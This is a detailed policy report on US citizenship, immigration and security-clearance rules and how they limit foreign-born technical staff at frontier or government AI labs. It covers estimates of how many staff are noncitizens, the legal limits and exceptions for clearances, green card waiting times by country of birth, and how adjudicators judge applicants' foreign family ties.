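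That rate is probably too high for a frontier lab. The census average includes retired people who arrived in the 1970s, while lab researchers tend to be young and many came recently as students. Researchers from India and China, the two largest sources of immigrant talent, can also wait years for the green card they need before citizenship. There seems to be no published naturalization rate for lab staff. This estimate therefore assumes that 250 of the 650 foreign-born staff have lived in the US for more than 12 years and 70% of them have naturalized, while only 10% of the other 400, who came later, have done so. That makes 215 naturalized citizens (175 plus 40), about a third of the foreign-born staff. The remaining 435, about 44% of the lab's technical staff, would not be citizens.

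The estimate depends heavily on the assumed naturalization rate. If plausible rates run from 25% to 45%, the same lab would have between about 360 and 490 noncitizens. If the rate is fixed at a third and the foreign-born share varies from 55% to 70%, the range is narrower, from about 370 to 470. A reliable naturalization rate for AI staff would therefore improve the estimate more than another survey of researchers' birthplaces.

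### A range for each status

The estimates below apply those two ranges to US-based technical staff at frontier labs. They are results of the calculation above, not of a survey.

| Status | Estimated share | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen by birth | 30–45% | Fairly firm for researchers, since several measures agree; weaker for engineers |
| Naturalized citizen | 15–30% | Weak, because it depends on an assumed naturalization rate |
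| Permanent resident | 10–35% | Little better than a guess |
| Visa holder | 10–35% | Little better than a guess |
| Foreign national abroad | Not included | Varies with the size of a lab's overseas offices |

Permanent residents and visa holders together make up about 30–50% of the staff. The table assumes that each group accounts for between one-third and two-thirds of them, because no public data show the split. The split makes no difference for clearances, but under an export control order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, it could determine whether a lab lost a tenth or a third of its technical staff.

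Shares also vary between labs and teams. A research group of recent doctoral graduates could easily be more than half noncitizen, while a security or government sales team might have hardly any noncitizens. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its share could depend heavily on whether overseas staff are counted.

A lab could replace most of these estimates with a count based on the citizenship status in its own hiring records. Those records don't distinguish citizens by birth from naturalized ones, and employers don't have to update them when someone naturalizes. The count would therefore list as noncitizens some employees who have since naturalized and become eligible for a clearance, and the lab would have to identify them by asking employees about their current status.

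## Who is eligible, and the exceptions for non-citizens

The citizenship requirement for security clearances comes from an executive order. In a 1994 law, which ProPublica reproduces in part, Congress told the president to set procedures for access to classified information by executive order or regulation, but did not itself require citizenship. President Bill Clinton added that requirement in *Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register. The order limits eligibility to US citizens who have been investigated, with a few exceptions.

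### The rule in each part of the system

Clinton's order defines "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors, consultants and anyone who works under a government grant, so it binds private labs with classified contracts as well as the civil service. Officials must resolve any doubt about a person in favor of national security, but they may not discriminate by national origin. They cannot, for example, reject naturalized citizens just because they were born in Shanghai.

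For SCI, the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) also requires citizenship and lets fewer people grant exceptions. The head of an intelligence agency can excuse other problems, such as a relative whom a foreign government might pressure, but only the Director or a designee can waive the citizenship requirement, and only after receiving a "letter of compelling need". Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, therefore also controls whether any foreign researcher could work with SCI at a government AI lab.

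Companies with classified contracts follow the federal industrial security rule (32 CFR part 117), under which they must "make every effort" to keep noncitizens out of jobs that may require classified access. The rule also denies noncitizens temporary access, which may let a US citizen with a clean record start classified work before the investigation ends. Noncitizens have to wait for the final decision.

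Under the Department of Energy's order *Personnel Security* (2022), last amended in 2024, officials process for Q and L authorizations only US citizens who are at least 18.

### Federal jobs and federal pay

Citizenship rules can keep a foreign researcher out of a government job even when the work requires no access to classified information. Executive Order 11935, which Gerald Ford signed in 1976, reserves the competitive service, the ordinary civil service jobs that agencies fill by open competition, for US citizens and for people from territories such as American Samoa who are US nationals. Ford issued the order a few months after the Supreme Court, in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, struck down a similar rule that the Civil Service Commission had made on its own authority. The Office of Personnel Management can allow exceptions, in practice when an agency cannot find a qualified citizen. Agencies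 can also hire into the excepted service, which has its own hiring procedures and which the order does not cover.

Congress's yearly spending bills set a second limit, which also applies to the excepted service. The version the House passed for fiscal 2026, as posted on the site Bill Sponsor, lets agencies pay an employee stationed in the continental United States only if the person is a citizen, owes allegiance to the United States, is a permanent resident seeking citizenship, or is a refugee or asylee who has declared an intention to become a citizen. The list does not include visa holders. A permanent resident who fails to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible may lose the exception.

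The Trump administration proposed a stricter version in its fiscal 2027 budget. The White House's *General Provisions Government-Wide* (2026) would drop the exceptions for permanent residents, refugees and asylees, though people already in government jobs when the bill became law could stay. Congress decides the final wording, and the proposal has no effect unless it is enacted.

The Pentagon has more freedom than other agencies to hire noncitizens, because a separate law exempts it from statutory limits on employing and paying them. A Pentagon AI lab could therefore pay a foreign researcher on a visa for unclassified work if it found a way around Ford's order, such as hiring the researcher into an excepted post.

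Neither hiring limit applies to a lab run by a contractor. Triad pays the staff at Los Alamos, so they are not government employees under Ford's order or the spending bills, although Clinton's order counts them as employees for clearances. The limits also don't apply to a frontier lab that stays private. A private employer generally may not reserve unclassified jobs for citizens, since immigration law forbids it to reject most permanent residents because of their citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

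The limit on paying non-citizens extends to any agency "the majority of the stock of which" the government owns. If the government took a majority stake in a frontier lab and ran it as an agency, the lab's foreign staff might come under the limit. Under a contract for the same work, they would stay on a private payroll.

Contractor-operated labs have their own restrictions, which can apply even to unclassified work. The Department of Energy order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (March 2026) implements a law that Congress passed in December 2024. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, except for areas open to the public. The Energy Secretary or the head of the department's nuclear weapons agency can waive the ban for one person at a time, but must certify to Congress that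 the visit serves national security. The order makes no exception for people with green cards.

Another provision could disrupt research teams at any of the department's laboratories. A foreign national from a country on the department's sensitive list may not directly supervise a contractor employee who holds a clearance unless a senior official grants a waiver. The list has included China, India, Israel and Taiwan. If an Indian researcher leads a team of ten on unclassified work and two of them get clearances for a side project, the lab would have to get a waiver or give those two a new manager.

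### Limited access authorizations

The main exception to the citizenship rule is the limited access authorization. It covers only specified information for one project or contract, and it is not a clearance. Clinton's order sets four conditions for granting it.

- **Compelling need.** The agency must have a compelling reason connected to its mission. For contractors, the industrial rule requires an urgent need on a specific contract and that no "cleared or clearable" citizen be readily available.
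- **Special expertise.** The person must have skills that the project needs. The industrial rule and the Energy Department both describe these as "unique or unusual".
- **A background that officials can investigate.** The investigation must be able to cover the previous ten years of the person's life.
- **A ceiling set by nationality.** The person may see nothing more highly classified than what the US government would release to the country of which they are currently a citizen.

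Whether a person meets the ten-year condition depends on where they have lived. For a researcher who moved to the US from Paris four years ago, investigators would need to check six years in France, and French authorities would probably help. If those six years were in Iran, investigators would have little chance of checking them. Someone who came to California for a doctorate 12 years ago might meet the condition easily, whatever their nationality.

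The ceiling depends on current citizenship, not place of birth. An engineer born in Tehran who is now only a Canadian citizen would be subject to Canada's ceiling, which is high. An engineer with only Chinese citizenship would be subject to China's, which is very low because the United States shares almost no classified information with China.

An agency head or the agency's senior security official can waive these conditions, but only to "further substantial national security interests". In principle, an agency could therefore admit a Chinese citizen to a classified AI project. If that person worked for a contractor, the industrial rule would also apply, and it includes the same ceiling but not this exception.

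Under the industrial rule, even a non-citizen who meets every condition for a limited access authorization cannot use it to see Top Secret information, Restricted Data, communications security information, intelligence information, or secrets supplied by another government. The Energy Department also excludes special access programs and cryptographic information. A lab could therefore request authorizations for a few foreign researchers if it classified its model weights as Secret, but not if it classified them as Top Secret. The NSA's proposed clearances for code-breaking research would be especially hard on foreign cryptographers, since most of what they would need to see probably falls into an excluded category.

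The Energy Department's procedure shows how much work each case takes:

1. The senior official in charge of the program sends the personnel security office a detailed justification.
2. That office interviews the researcher about family and contacts abroad, use of their foreign citizenship, and any links to foreign governments or state-owned companies. It may ask counterintelligence staff for a preliminary assessment, which can end the process.
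3. The director of personnel security at headquarters decides whether to begin an investigation.
4. Investigators do the full background check for a Top Secret clearance, although the researcher will never be allowed to see Top Secret information.
5. The security office judges the results and may ask for a longer counterintelligence assessment. The director then makes a final decision.
6. The program official has to justify the authorization again every year.

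If the department later revokes the authorization, the researcher does not get the review that it offers to people with clearances.

No agency appears to publish how many of these authorizations are in force. A Department of Energy guide for applicants, archived in 2004, describes the recipients as few and "generally world-class scientists", but it covers only that department.

The procedure could work for a few exceptional researchers, but it would be difficult to use for a whole lab. In the earlier example of a lab with 1,000 technical staff, about 435 were noncitizens. The lab would have to show separately for each one that no citizen could do the job. That might be possible for the inventor of a new training method, but it would be much harder for an engineer who maintains the training code alongside a dozen American colleagues with similar skills.

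### Allied clearances and dual citizenship

Some non-citizens can see classified US information because their own government has cleared them. Under the Energy Department's clearance order, a foreign government can send a "security assurance" confirming that it has investigated the person and granted the equivalent of a clearance. The department may then give that person access without the procedure for a limited access authorization. The United States has also negotiated agreements with certain governments on exchanging classified information with each other's companies, according to a copy of the industrial rule at CustomsMobile.

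A government AI lab could use this route to bring in staff from, say, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government and could sponsor its own people for British clearances. The route would be less useful for hiring foreigners who already work at American frontier labs. Few of them are likely to have clearances from their home countries, and a government may be reluctant to investigate a citizen who has spent the past decade in San Francisco working for an American company.

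A similar but narrower exception covers NATO information. A citizen of a member country may see it with a certificate from their own government, but only for work on a specific NATO contract. The certificate does not give access to US classified information.

Britain and the United States share some nuclear weapons information under their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, and the Energy Department handles visits under that agreement separately. These arrangements were made for people in the British nuclear weapons program, so they would not help most British AI researchers.

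Dual citizens need no exception if one of their citizenships is American, because Clinton's order does not require US citizenship to be their only one. According to *DOE O 472.2 Chg 2 (PgChg), Personnel Security* (Kindle, 2014), the Energy Department changed its rules in 2014 so that dual citizens would receive a counterintelligence review before gaining access. Under the current order, officials are to identify dual citizens, but dual citizenship alone "is not a counterintelligence indicator". Adjudicators may still ask how a person has used the other citizenship.

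The department also exempts US citizens from its March 2026 order on foreign nationals. It is less clear whether the exemption covers Americans who are also Russian or Iranian citizens at the three weapons laboratories, because the ban there applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the order. The department probably did not intend to keep American citizens out.

### Four researchers

Suppose four people apply to work on a model whose weights the government has classified as Secret. All four have the skills, and none has a criminal record or serious debts.

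A researcher born in Hyderabad who became a US citizen in 2021 is eligible for a Secret clearance and, if her job later requires it, for Top Secret, SCI or a Q authorization. She can also take an ordinary federal job. Her naturalization certificate proves her citizenship. She is no longer an Indian citizen, because India does not allow its citizens to hold a second nationality. Her parents in Hyderabad may matter in adjudication, but they don't affect her eligibility under the citizenship rule.

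Her British colleague has an O-1 visa and has lived in California for six years, after four in London. An agency outside the Pentagon generally could not pay him. A contractor or private lab could employ him on unclassified work and seek a limited access authorization for him to see the weights. His past ten years should be easy to investigate, so the outcome would probably depend on whether a suitable citizen was available and whether officials would release the weights to Britain. If they marked the weights as closed to all foreign nationals, he could not see them under this procedure.

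The third applicant is a Chinese citizen with a green card who has lived in the United States for 12 years. Investigators could cover the past decade without going to China, and she may be the best qualified of the four. But her nationality limits the classified information she could see, so she would need a special exception from the head of the agency. She could not enter Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, even for unclassified work, without a waiver certified to Congress. Other Energy Department laboratories could employ her, though she would need an under secretary's approval if her work involved a technology on the department's restricted list. A private lab could keep her on unclassified work, including work with export-controlled technology.

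The last applicant grew up in Toronto and has held both Canadian and US citizenship since birth, because her mother is American. She counts as a US citizen, so she can apply for any clearance or federal job. If she had only Canadian citizenship, she would be in nearly the same position as the British researcher, even with the same upbringing, education and relatives.

### Who could change the rules

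A president could remove much of the citizenship barrier without Congress, as the table shows.

| Barrier | Source | Who could change it or make exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances only for citizens | Executive order | The president; agencies can grant limited access |
| SCI only for citizens | Intelligence directive, under the president's order | The Director of National Intelligence |
| Limits on access for contractors' foreign staff | Federal regulation | The Defense Department, through a new regulation |
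| Q and L authorizations only for citizens | Energy Department order, under the president's order | The president and the Energy Secretary |
| Most civil service jobs only for citizens | Executive order | The president; the Office of Personnel Management in particular cases |
| No federal pay for most noncitizens | Yearly spending law | Congress |
| Citizens of four countries barred from the weapons laboratories | Law | Congress; the Energy Secretary or the head of the nuclear weapons agency by waiver |

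The Atomic Energy Act is a partial exception. It requires an investigation before a person gains access to Restricted Data but does not mention citizenship. The Department of Energy and the president added that requirement. However, the Act restricts sharing the data with other countries, so a president who wanted to give foreign nationals access could face a legal challenge. Officials have made exceptions to citizenship rules for nuclear work before, notably for Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the British team at Los Alamos during the Second World War.

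A president could quickly write an amendment to Clinton's order that would, for example, let permanent residents from allied countries hold Secret clearances for AI work. These residents would still have to pass an investigation, and agencies would still have to withhold anything other governments had shared on condition that only Americans see it. Such a change looks unlikely under the present administration, which has proposed narrowing the exceptions for noncitizens in federal jobs.

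Agencies could grant more limited access authorizations under the current rules, since none of these texts caps the number. An agency that accepted a shortage of experienced AI researchers as an urgent need could approve dozens of authorizations at the Secret level, if it had enough staff to process the cases and was willing to defend each one.

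## How long it takes a foreign researcher to become a citizen

Unless an agency makes an exception, a foreign researcher has to become a US citizen before an employer can put them forward for a clearance. Someone who starts the process in January 2027 could finish in a little over six years if they were born in France, but might need 18 years or more if they were born in India. Few researchers now on temporary visas could become citizens before 2032, except by marrying an American.

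### From a temporary visa to the oath

The usual route has six steps.

1. The researcher comes to the United States on a temporary visa, such as a student visa, an H-1B or an O-1. An H-1B normally lasts up to six years, but workers stuck in the green card queue can keep extending it.
2. The employer petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles immigration applications, for a green card for the researcher. Most AI staff would use one of two categories. EB-1 includes people of "extraordinary ability" and outstanding researchers, and EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees. For most EB-2 jobs the employer must first advertise the post and satisfy the Labor Department that no qualified American is available. Researchers can petition for themselves if they have extraordinary ability or if USCIS agrees that their work serves the national interest.
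3. The researcher gets a priority date, which marks their place in the queue. It is the day the Labor Department received the employer's application or, where the job needs no such application, the day USCIS received the petition.
4. The researcher waits for a green card. Each month the State Department publishes the Visa Bulletin, which gives a cutoff date for each category and country. Only people with earlier priority dates can get a green card that month. If a category is "current", it has no queue.
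5. The researcher lives in the United States as a permanent resident for five years, or three if they are married to and living with a citizen. They must spend at least half of that time in the country. A year at a lab's London office would usually cost them most of the time they had built up.
6. The researcher applies for naturalization, up to 90 days before the five years end. USCIS checks their background, interviews them, and tests their English and their knowledge of American government. They become a citizen on taking the oath, and an employer could begin the clearance process the next day.

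Years on a temporary visa don't count toward the five years required for citizenship. In 2025 the government denied a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the US for 12 years, according to Aaj English TV's *Canadian OpenAI researcher denied US green card, says scientist*. If it had approved her application, she would still have been five years away from citizenship.

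### The arithmetic of the queue

In 1990 Congress set the supply of employment-based green cards at about 140,000 a year. Workers' spouses and children count toward that total, and in most years they receive more than half of the green cards. That leaves fewer than 70,000 a year for workers in all occupations combined.

Congress also capped each country's share of employment and family green cards combined at 7%. Business Today's *US December 2025 visa bulletin* (2025) gives the family limit for fiscal 2026 as 226,000. Adding the 140,000 employment green cards makes 366,000, so the cap for one country is 25,620. When a country's applicants would exceed the cap, the State Department divides the country's share among the categories in proportion to their size. EB-2 receives 28.6% of the employment green cards, or about 40,000, so a country at the cap, such as India, gets about 2,800 of them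 (7%). If half of those go to workers' family members, only about 1,400 Indian-born workers a year can get an EB-2 green card, and AI engineers compete with doctors and accountants for those places.

The Congressional Research Service calculated in *The Employment-Based Immigration Backlog* (2020) that India's EB-2 queue would take 195 years to clear at its current rate. The queue held about 568,000 people, including family members, and about 2,900 a year were leaving it with green cards. Nobody will wait 195 years, because people also leave the queue when they move to other categories, marry Americans, leave the country or die. But an Indian engineer who joins the end of the queue can't plan on getting a green card from it.

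Applicants from countries over the cap can receive green cards that other countries leave unused, starting with those who have waited longest. This helps Indian and Chinese applicants in EB-1, where most other countries have no queue. It now does little for them in EB-2, because the rest of the world has a queue there too. The EB-2 cutoff for the rest of the world in November 2026 was April 1, 2025, according to NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026).

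Cutoffs can also move backward. India's EB-2 cutoff had reached July 15, 2014, but in June 2026 the State Department moved it back to September 1, 2013, according to NoticeWatch. Indian applicants then used up their country's share for the fiscal year, and the law firm Fredrikson told clients that no more EB-2 green cards would be available to Indians until October. In December the cutoff was November 1, 2013, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). An Indian engineer with a priority date of January 2014 could have received a green card in May 2026 but not in December.

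### Birthplace, not citizenship

The cap applies by country of birth, not citizenship. The Visa Bulletin's column for China is headed "China – mainland born", as reproduced in UT Southwestern's *June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). An engineer who was born in Hyderabad, moved to Toronto as a baby and has only Canadian citizenship waits in India's queue, while her younger brother, born in Toronto, does not.

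The limit on what classified information a limited access authorization can cover, by contrast, depends on current citizenship. This engineer would therefore be subject to the limit for Canadians, even though she would wait for a green card in the queue for people born in India.

The main exception is marriage. A researcher whose husband was born in France can use his country of birth instead of her own, even if he isn't an American citizen.

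### Four timelines

The table shows when researchers who enter the queue in January 2027 could become citizens. It assumes that each cutoff advances by one month every month, that USCIS takes a year to decide a green card application, and that naturalization takes six months from application to oath. Where there is a queue, USCIS can do its processing while the researcher waits.

| Researcher | Category | Latest cutoff | Green card | Citizenship |
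|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in France | EB-1 | None | January 2028 | April 2033 |
| Born in China | EB-1 | August 1, 2023 | May 2030 | August 2035 |
| Born in India | EB-1 | February 1, 2023 | November 2030 | February 2036 |
| Born in India | EB-2 | November 1, 2013 | February 2040 | May 2045 |

India's cutoffs are from the December 2026 bulletin, and China's cutoff is from the November bulletin. Business Standard's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) reports little change for employment-based applicants between the two months.

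Most of the French-born researcher's wait is the five years of residence, which no employer can shorten. Applying under EB-2 would add about eight months because the November cutoff for most countries was 21 months earlier than her priority date. The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026) reports that the cutoff did not move in December. If she married an American, she could get a green card outside the annual limits and become a citizen in about 2031.

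The estimate for the Chinese-born researcher is less certain because it depends on how fast the cutoff moves. At half the assumed speed, she would get her green card in October 2033 and become a citizen in January 2039. She may be able to file her green card application about a year before her turn, because USCIS often accepts applications under a second, later set of cutoffs. Filing early would get her a work permit and make it easier to change employers, but her five years of permanent residence would not start until she got the green card.

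The Indian-born engineer faces by far the longest wait, and the date in the table is optimistic. If the queue moves at half the speed assumed there, he would become a citizen in 2058. His best option is to qualify for EB-1, which could save nine years, and he could keep his old priority date. If he had joined the EB-2 queue in 2020 and USCIS approved an EB-1 petition for him now, his priority date would be earlier than the EB-1 cutoff and he could get a green card without waiting further.

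Among a lab's Indian staff, a scientist with well-known papers has a good chance at EB-1. An engineer who keeps a training cluster running may be just as valuable to the lab but have little public work to show USCIS.

Chinese-born applicants in EB-2 are nearly eight years ahead of Indian-born applicants, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin* (2026). EB-1 is still faster for Chinese-born applicants.

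Some current staff will finish much sooner because they are already partway through. A researcher who got a green card in early 2022 can apply for citizenship around the end of 2026. Under the present rules, the number of employees a lab could put forward for clearances will grow each year, and a lab could speed this up by helping eligible permanent residents apply. Some will not want to apply, because India and China require people who become citizens of another country to give up their original citizenship.

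### The fast routes

Three existing laws let the government skip parts of this process, but none was designed for hiring hundreds of people.

The quickest route is a provision of the Immigration and Nationality Act for people who have made "an extraordinary contribution" to national security or to US intelligence activities. The immigration authorities and the head of the intelligence agencies must agree that a person qualifies. An applicant who qualifies needs only one year of continuous residence in the United States. The law allows five of these naturalizations a year nationwide. Even if the lab in the earlier example received all five places every year, naturalizing its 435 noncitizens would take 87 years. The contribution must already have been made, so the government can't use the provision to recruit someone for what they might do.

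The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets the government admit up to 100 people a year as permanent residents, regardless of the ordinary immigration rules, if their admission serves national security or is essential to the intelligence mission. Family members count toward the 100, so if each researcher brought a spouse and one child, the law could admit at most 33 researchers a year. The lab would also have to compete for places with the defectors and foreign agents the law was written for. This route could be very useful for an Indian engineer because he would skip the green card queue, but he would normally still need five years of permanent residence to become a citizen.

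There is no annual limit on naturalizations through military service. Under an order that President George W. Bush signed in 2002, which still applies, people who serve honorably can apply for citizenship without completing the usual five years of permanent residence, and service in the Selected Reserve counts. A permanent resident at a lab could enlist in the reserves and become a citizen years sooner. She would have to meet the military's age and fitness standards, complete training and accept that she might be sent away from the lab. Visa holders generally can't enlist. From 2009 to 2016, a Pentagon program let about 10,000 people without green cards enlist for their medical or language skills, but the Pentagon stopped taking recruits because of security concerns. The program is the closest recent precedent for naturalizing large numbers of people with scarce skills.

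### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has made several steps in the process harder or less predictable, without changing the annual limits.

Some changes affect entry. The government extended the $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions through September 2027, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). A court has blocked the fee, so the extension matters only if a higher court restores it. A rule that took effect in February 2026 favors H-1B applicants whose pay is high for their own occupation. When the rule was still a proposal, Kraus pointed out that it could let a mid-career event planner outrank an AI engineer just starting out. In 2025 the administration proposed limiting student visas to four years, which is less than most doctorates take. Students who needed longer would have to apply for more time. In a survey that Kraus cites, 18% of international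 students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay said they would definitely not have come under such a rule, and another 31% said they probably would not have.

In May 2026, USCIS's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Will Grant ‘Adjustment of Status’ Only in Extraordinary Circumstances* (2026) announced that people in the country temporarily would have to return home to apply for a green card, with rare exceptions. The underlying memo is narrower, as JURIST's *US immigration memo directs most green card applicants to apply from abroad* (2026) explains. It tells officers to treat applications from inside the country as a favor they may refuse, but makes an exception for "dual-intent" visas such as the H-1B, whose holders may openly plan to stay. A week later, the Department of Homeland Security said the memo only reminded officers of their discretion, according to a New York Times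 report summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS directs green card applicants to undergo adjustment of status* (2026).

At a frontier lab, the memo probably creates more risk for O-1 holders than for H-1B holders, because the O-1 has only what *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* calls "quasi-dual intent". An O-1 researcher who had to apply from Paris would keep her priority date but might be away from her team for months. Lawyers' groups and others sued over this and a related policy in October, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *New Lawsuit Challenges Administration Policies Threatening Green Card Applicants with Family Separation*. Law360's *Trump's Green Card Policy Shift Must Be Blocked, Groups Say* reports that they asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to block the policies.

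Immigration processing also stopped completely for researchers from some countries. USCIS indefinitely paused immigration applications from nationals of the 39 countries on Trump's travel ban list, which includes Iran. A Rhode Island judge ruled the pause unlawful in June 2026 (Law360's *Judge Slams Gov't For 'Pretextual' Immigration Filing Pause*). The State Department separately stopped issuing immigrant visas to people from 75 countries, until a New York judge struck down that policy in August (Law360's *75-Country Immigrant Visa Freeze Ruled 'Patently Unlawful'*). The two policies delayed applicants by months that no timeline would have included.

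The changes to naturalization are milder. In August 2025 USCIS told officers to look for evidence of good character, such as community involvement and steady work, as well as for misconduct. It also revived interviews with applicants' neighbors and colleagues, which it had dropped decades earlier. In October 2025 it introduced a longer civics test that requires 12 correct answers out of 20. Few AI researchers are likely to fail because of these changes, though extra checks could delay the oath.

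Trump's Gold Card offers faster approval of a green card to applicants who pay a $15,000 processing fee and then $1 million. But Kraus notes that the country limits still apply, so Indian and Chinese applicants could pay and still wait for years.

### Proposals for a shorter path

*Strengthening America's AI Workforce* proposes changes that its authors think the administration could make without Congress. The largest is to "recapture" more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized in past years but the government never issued. That is over two years' normal supply, and it could shorten the queues considerably if the country cap did not apply to those cards. It is uncertain whether the administration can legally do this alone, since Congress passed laws to authorize earlier recaptures in 2000 and 2005. The paper also proposes adding AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations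 for which employers can skip much of the Labor Department's process. That might save a French-born engineer in EB-2 a year, but it would help an Indian-born engineer much less because it adds no green cards.

Congress has come close to removing the country cap on employment-based green cards. The House voted 365 to 65 to remove it in 2019, and the Senate passed its own version in 2020, but the two chambers never agreed on a text. The Congressional Research Service found that removing the cap would change who waits without shortening the queue overall. Indian engineers would wait less, and researchers from countries such as France would begin to wait for years.

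*National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa* (Burke, 2024) proposed a visa for founders of companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. It would help few of the employees a government AI lab needs, and founders would still have to get green cards and wait to naturalize.

In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, who holds a senior national security post at OpenAI, argued for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers, whom she described as a "national strategic asset" (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). The effect of a faster pathway would depend on which stage it shortened. If Congress cut the residence period from five years to one, the French-born researcher in the table could become a citizen in 2029. The Indian-born engineer in EB-2 would still wait until 2041, because most of his delay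 comes before the green card. He would also need an exemption from the annual green card limits.

There are signs of support within the administration. A White House science and technology strategy from August 2026 commits the country to "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). A year earlier, the National Security Strategy had said that global talent "undercuts American workers".

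The main objection to an accelerated path to citizenship is the risk of espionage. A foreign intelligence service could place an agent in a lab who becomes a citizen within a year or two, before the government has had much time to notice anything wrong. Citizenship is also much harder to revoke than a visa. The objection became stronger on October 13, 2026, when the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters. Dwoskin and colleagues report that the arrest started a fierce debate about Silicon Valley's foreign workforce, which some technology leaders consider a security risk.

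However, the engineer had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. If the allegation is true, long residence did not prevent the crime, and he may already have been close to qualifying for citizenship by the ordinary route. Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets for their government but argues that labs can deter this with tighter cybersecurity and better vetting, perhaps with the government's help. An accelerated path could include such vetting before naturalization. New citizens would still have to pass a clearance investigation before seeing anything classified, though investigators would have fewer years of American records to check for recent arrivals.

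## How foreign relatives, contacts and loyalties are judged

A foreign-born researcher who becomes a US citizen can apply for a clearance, but officials may refuse it because of where the researcher's family lives. Recent decisions suggest that an engineer with a spotless record and elderly parents in China will probably lose if the case reaches a judge. An engineer with parents in Israel, and probably one with parents in India, has a much better chance.

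Officials throughout the executive branch apply the 13 guidelines in *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The same guidelines apply to Secret and Top Secret clearances and to SCI, and the Department of Energy adopted them in December 2017 for access to its own classified material. A researcher would therefore have to meet the same criteria at Los Alamos as at a private lab with a Pentagon contract.

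### What applicants disclose

Applicants start by filling out a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86. They list the names, citizenship and addresses of their parents, siblings, children and in-laws. For relatives who are foreign citizens, they also state how often they are in touch and whether the relative has ties to a foreign government.

They then name any other foreign citizen they or their spouse have had close or continuing contact with in the past seven years. They also list foreign trips over the same period, any foreign passports, and bank accounts, shares and property abroad. Other questions cover benefits from foreign governments, advice or work for foreign businesses, and conferences outside the United States. A researcher with co-authors in five countries and a conference abroad every year could spend days on the form.

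An applicant who hides an uncle in Beijing may be denied a clearance for the lie, even if the uncle would not have mattered. Under Directive 4, a deliberate omission is a separate ground for denial, and refusing to answer normally leads to denial.

### Allegiance, influence and preference

Adjudicators judge the "whole person", weighing all the reliable information they have about the applicant, good and bad. They consider nine factors, including how serious and recent any conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether the person has changed. Such factors are useful for judging a drunk-driving conviction at 22, but much less useful when the concern is a mother in Nanjing, because having a relative abroad is not misconduct and the applicant cannot change it. In such cases the most important factor is the potential for pressure or coercion.

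Three of the 13 guidelines deal with foreign ties and loyalty. Guideline A, on allegiance, covers people who take part in or sympathize with espionage, sabotage, terrorism or the use of force against the government. It has no test that an applicant could pass to prove loyalty. It rarely matters for an engineer whose only problem is family abroad.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, is the main obstacle for foreign-born researchers. An adjudicator may raise it over:

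- contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague that creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation
- ties to a foreign person, group or government that could conflict with the duty to protect secrets
- living with someone whose own ties create such a risk
- substantial property, investments or business interests abroad
- failure to report a foreign association, or contact with a foreign intelligence service
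- counterintelligence information that suggests clearing the person would be too risky

Several circumstances can ease these concerns. The relatives' country, jobs or activities may make it unlikely that the applicant would have to choose between the relatives and the United States. The applicant's ties to America may be so deep and long-standing that officials can expect the applicant to resolve any conflict in America's favor. Contact may be casual and infrequent, or the foreign assets too small or routine to be used to pressure the applicant. It also helps if the contact was for official US business, or if the applicant promptly reported it.

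Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns applicants' actions, such as acquiring another citizenship, hiding a foreign passport, entering or leaving the United States without using a US passport, or taking a job with a foreign government or army. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify an applicant. Applicants can also point out that they inherited the other citizenship, that they used its rights only before becoming American, or that the country poses little risk.

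An adjudicator may deny a clearance under a single guideline, but the directive allows approval with an exception if extra safeguards can control a specific risk. An agency that badly wanted a particular AI researcher could use this exception, for example by requiring more frequent reports on contact with relatives.

### Recent decisions on engineers with family abroad

If officials intend to deny a contractor's employee a clearance, they send a statement of reasons, and the employee can ask a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) to decide the case. DOHA publishes the decisions without the applicants' names.

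In July 2026 Judge Mark Harvey of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals refused a clearance to a mechanical engineer with parents in China (*ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, 2026). The engineer had come to the United States as a student in 2006, earned a doctorate there in 2010 and become a citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters were also citizens. His employer, a government contractor, rated his work "stellar". His mother had retired from the front desk of a local hospital, and his father, a former clerk at a government agency, had suffered a stroke. He spoke or texted with them once or twice a week, mostly about health and food.

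Harvey found no sign that the engineer would want to help China, but refused the clearance because Chinese officials might pressure the engineer's parents, for instance by stopping any pension they received, and so force him to choose between them and the United States. It made no difference that the authorities might never have heard of the parents, because DOHA's Appeal Board does not treat a relative's obscurity as a protection.

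The government had also cited the engineer's parents-in-law, who were Chinese citizens too. Harvey dismissed that concern because they had moved to the United States in 2024 and 2025 and held green cards. The deciding factor was therefore where the parents lived, rather than their citizenship.

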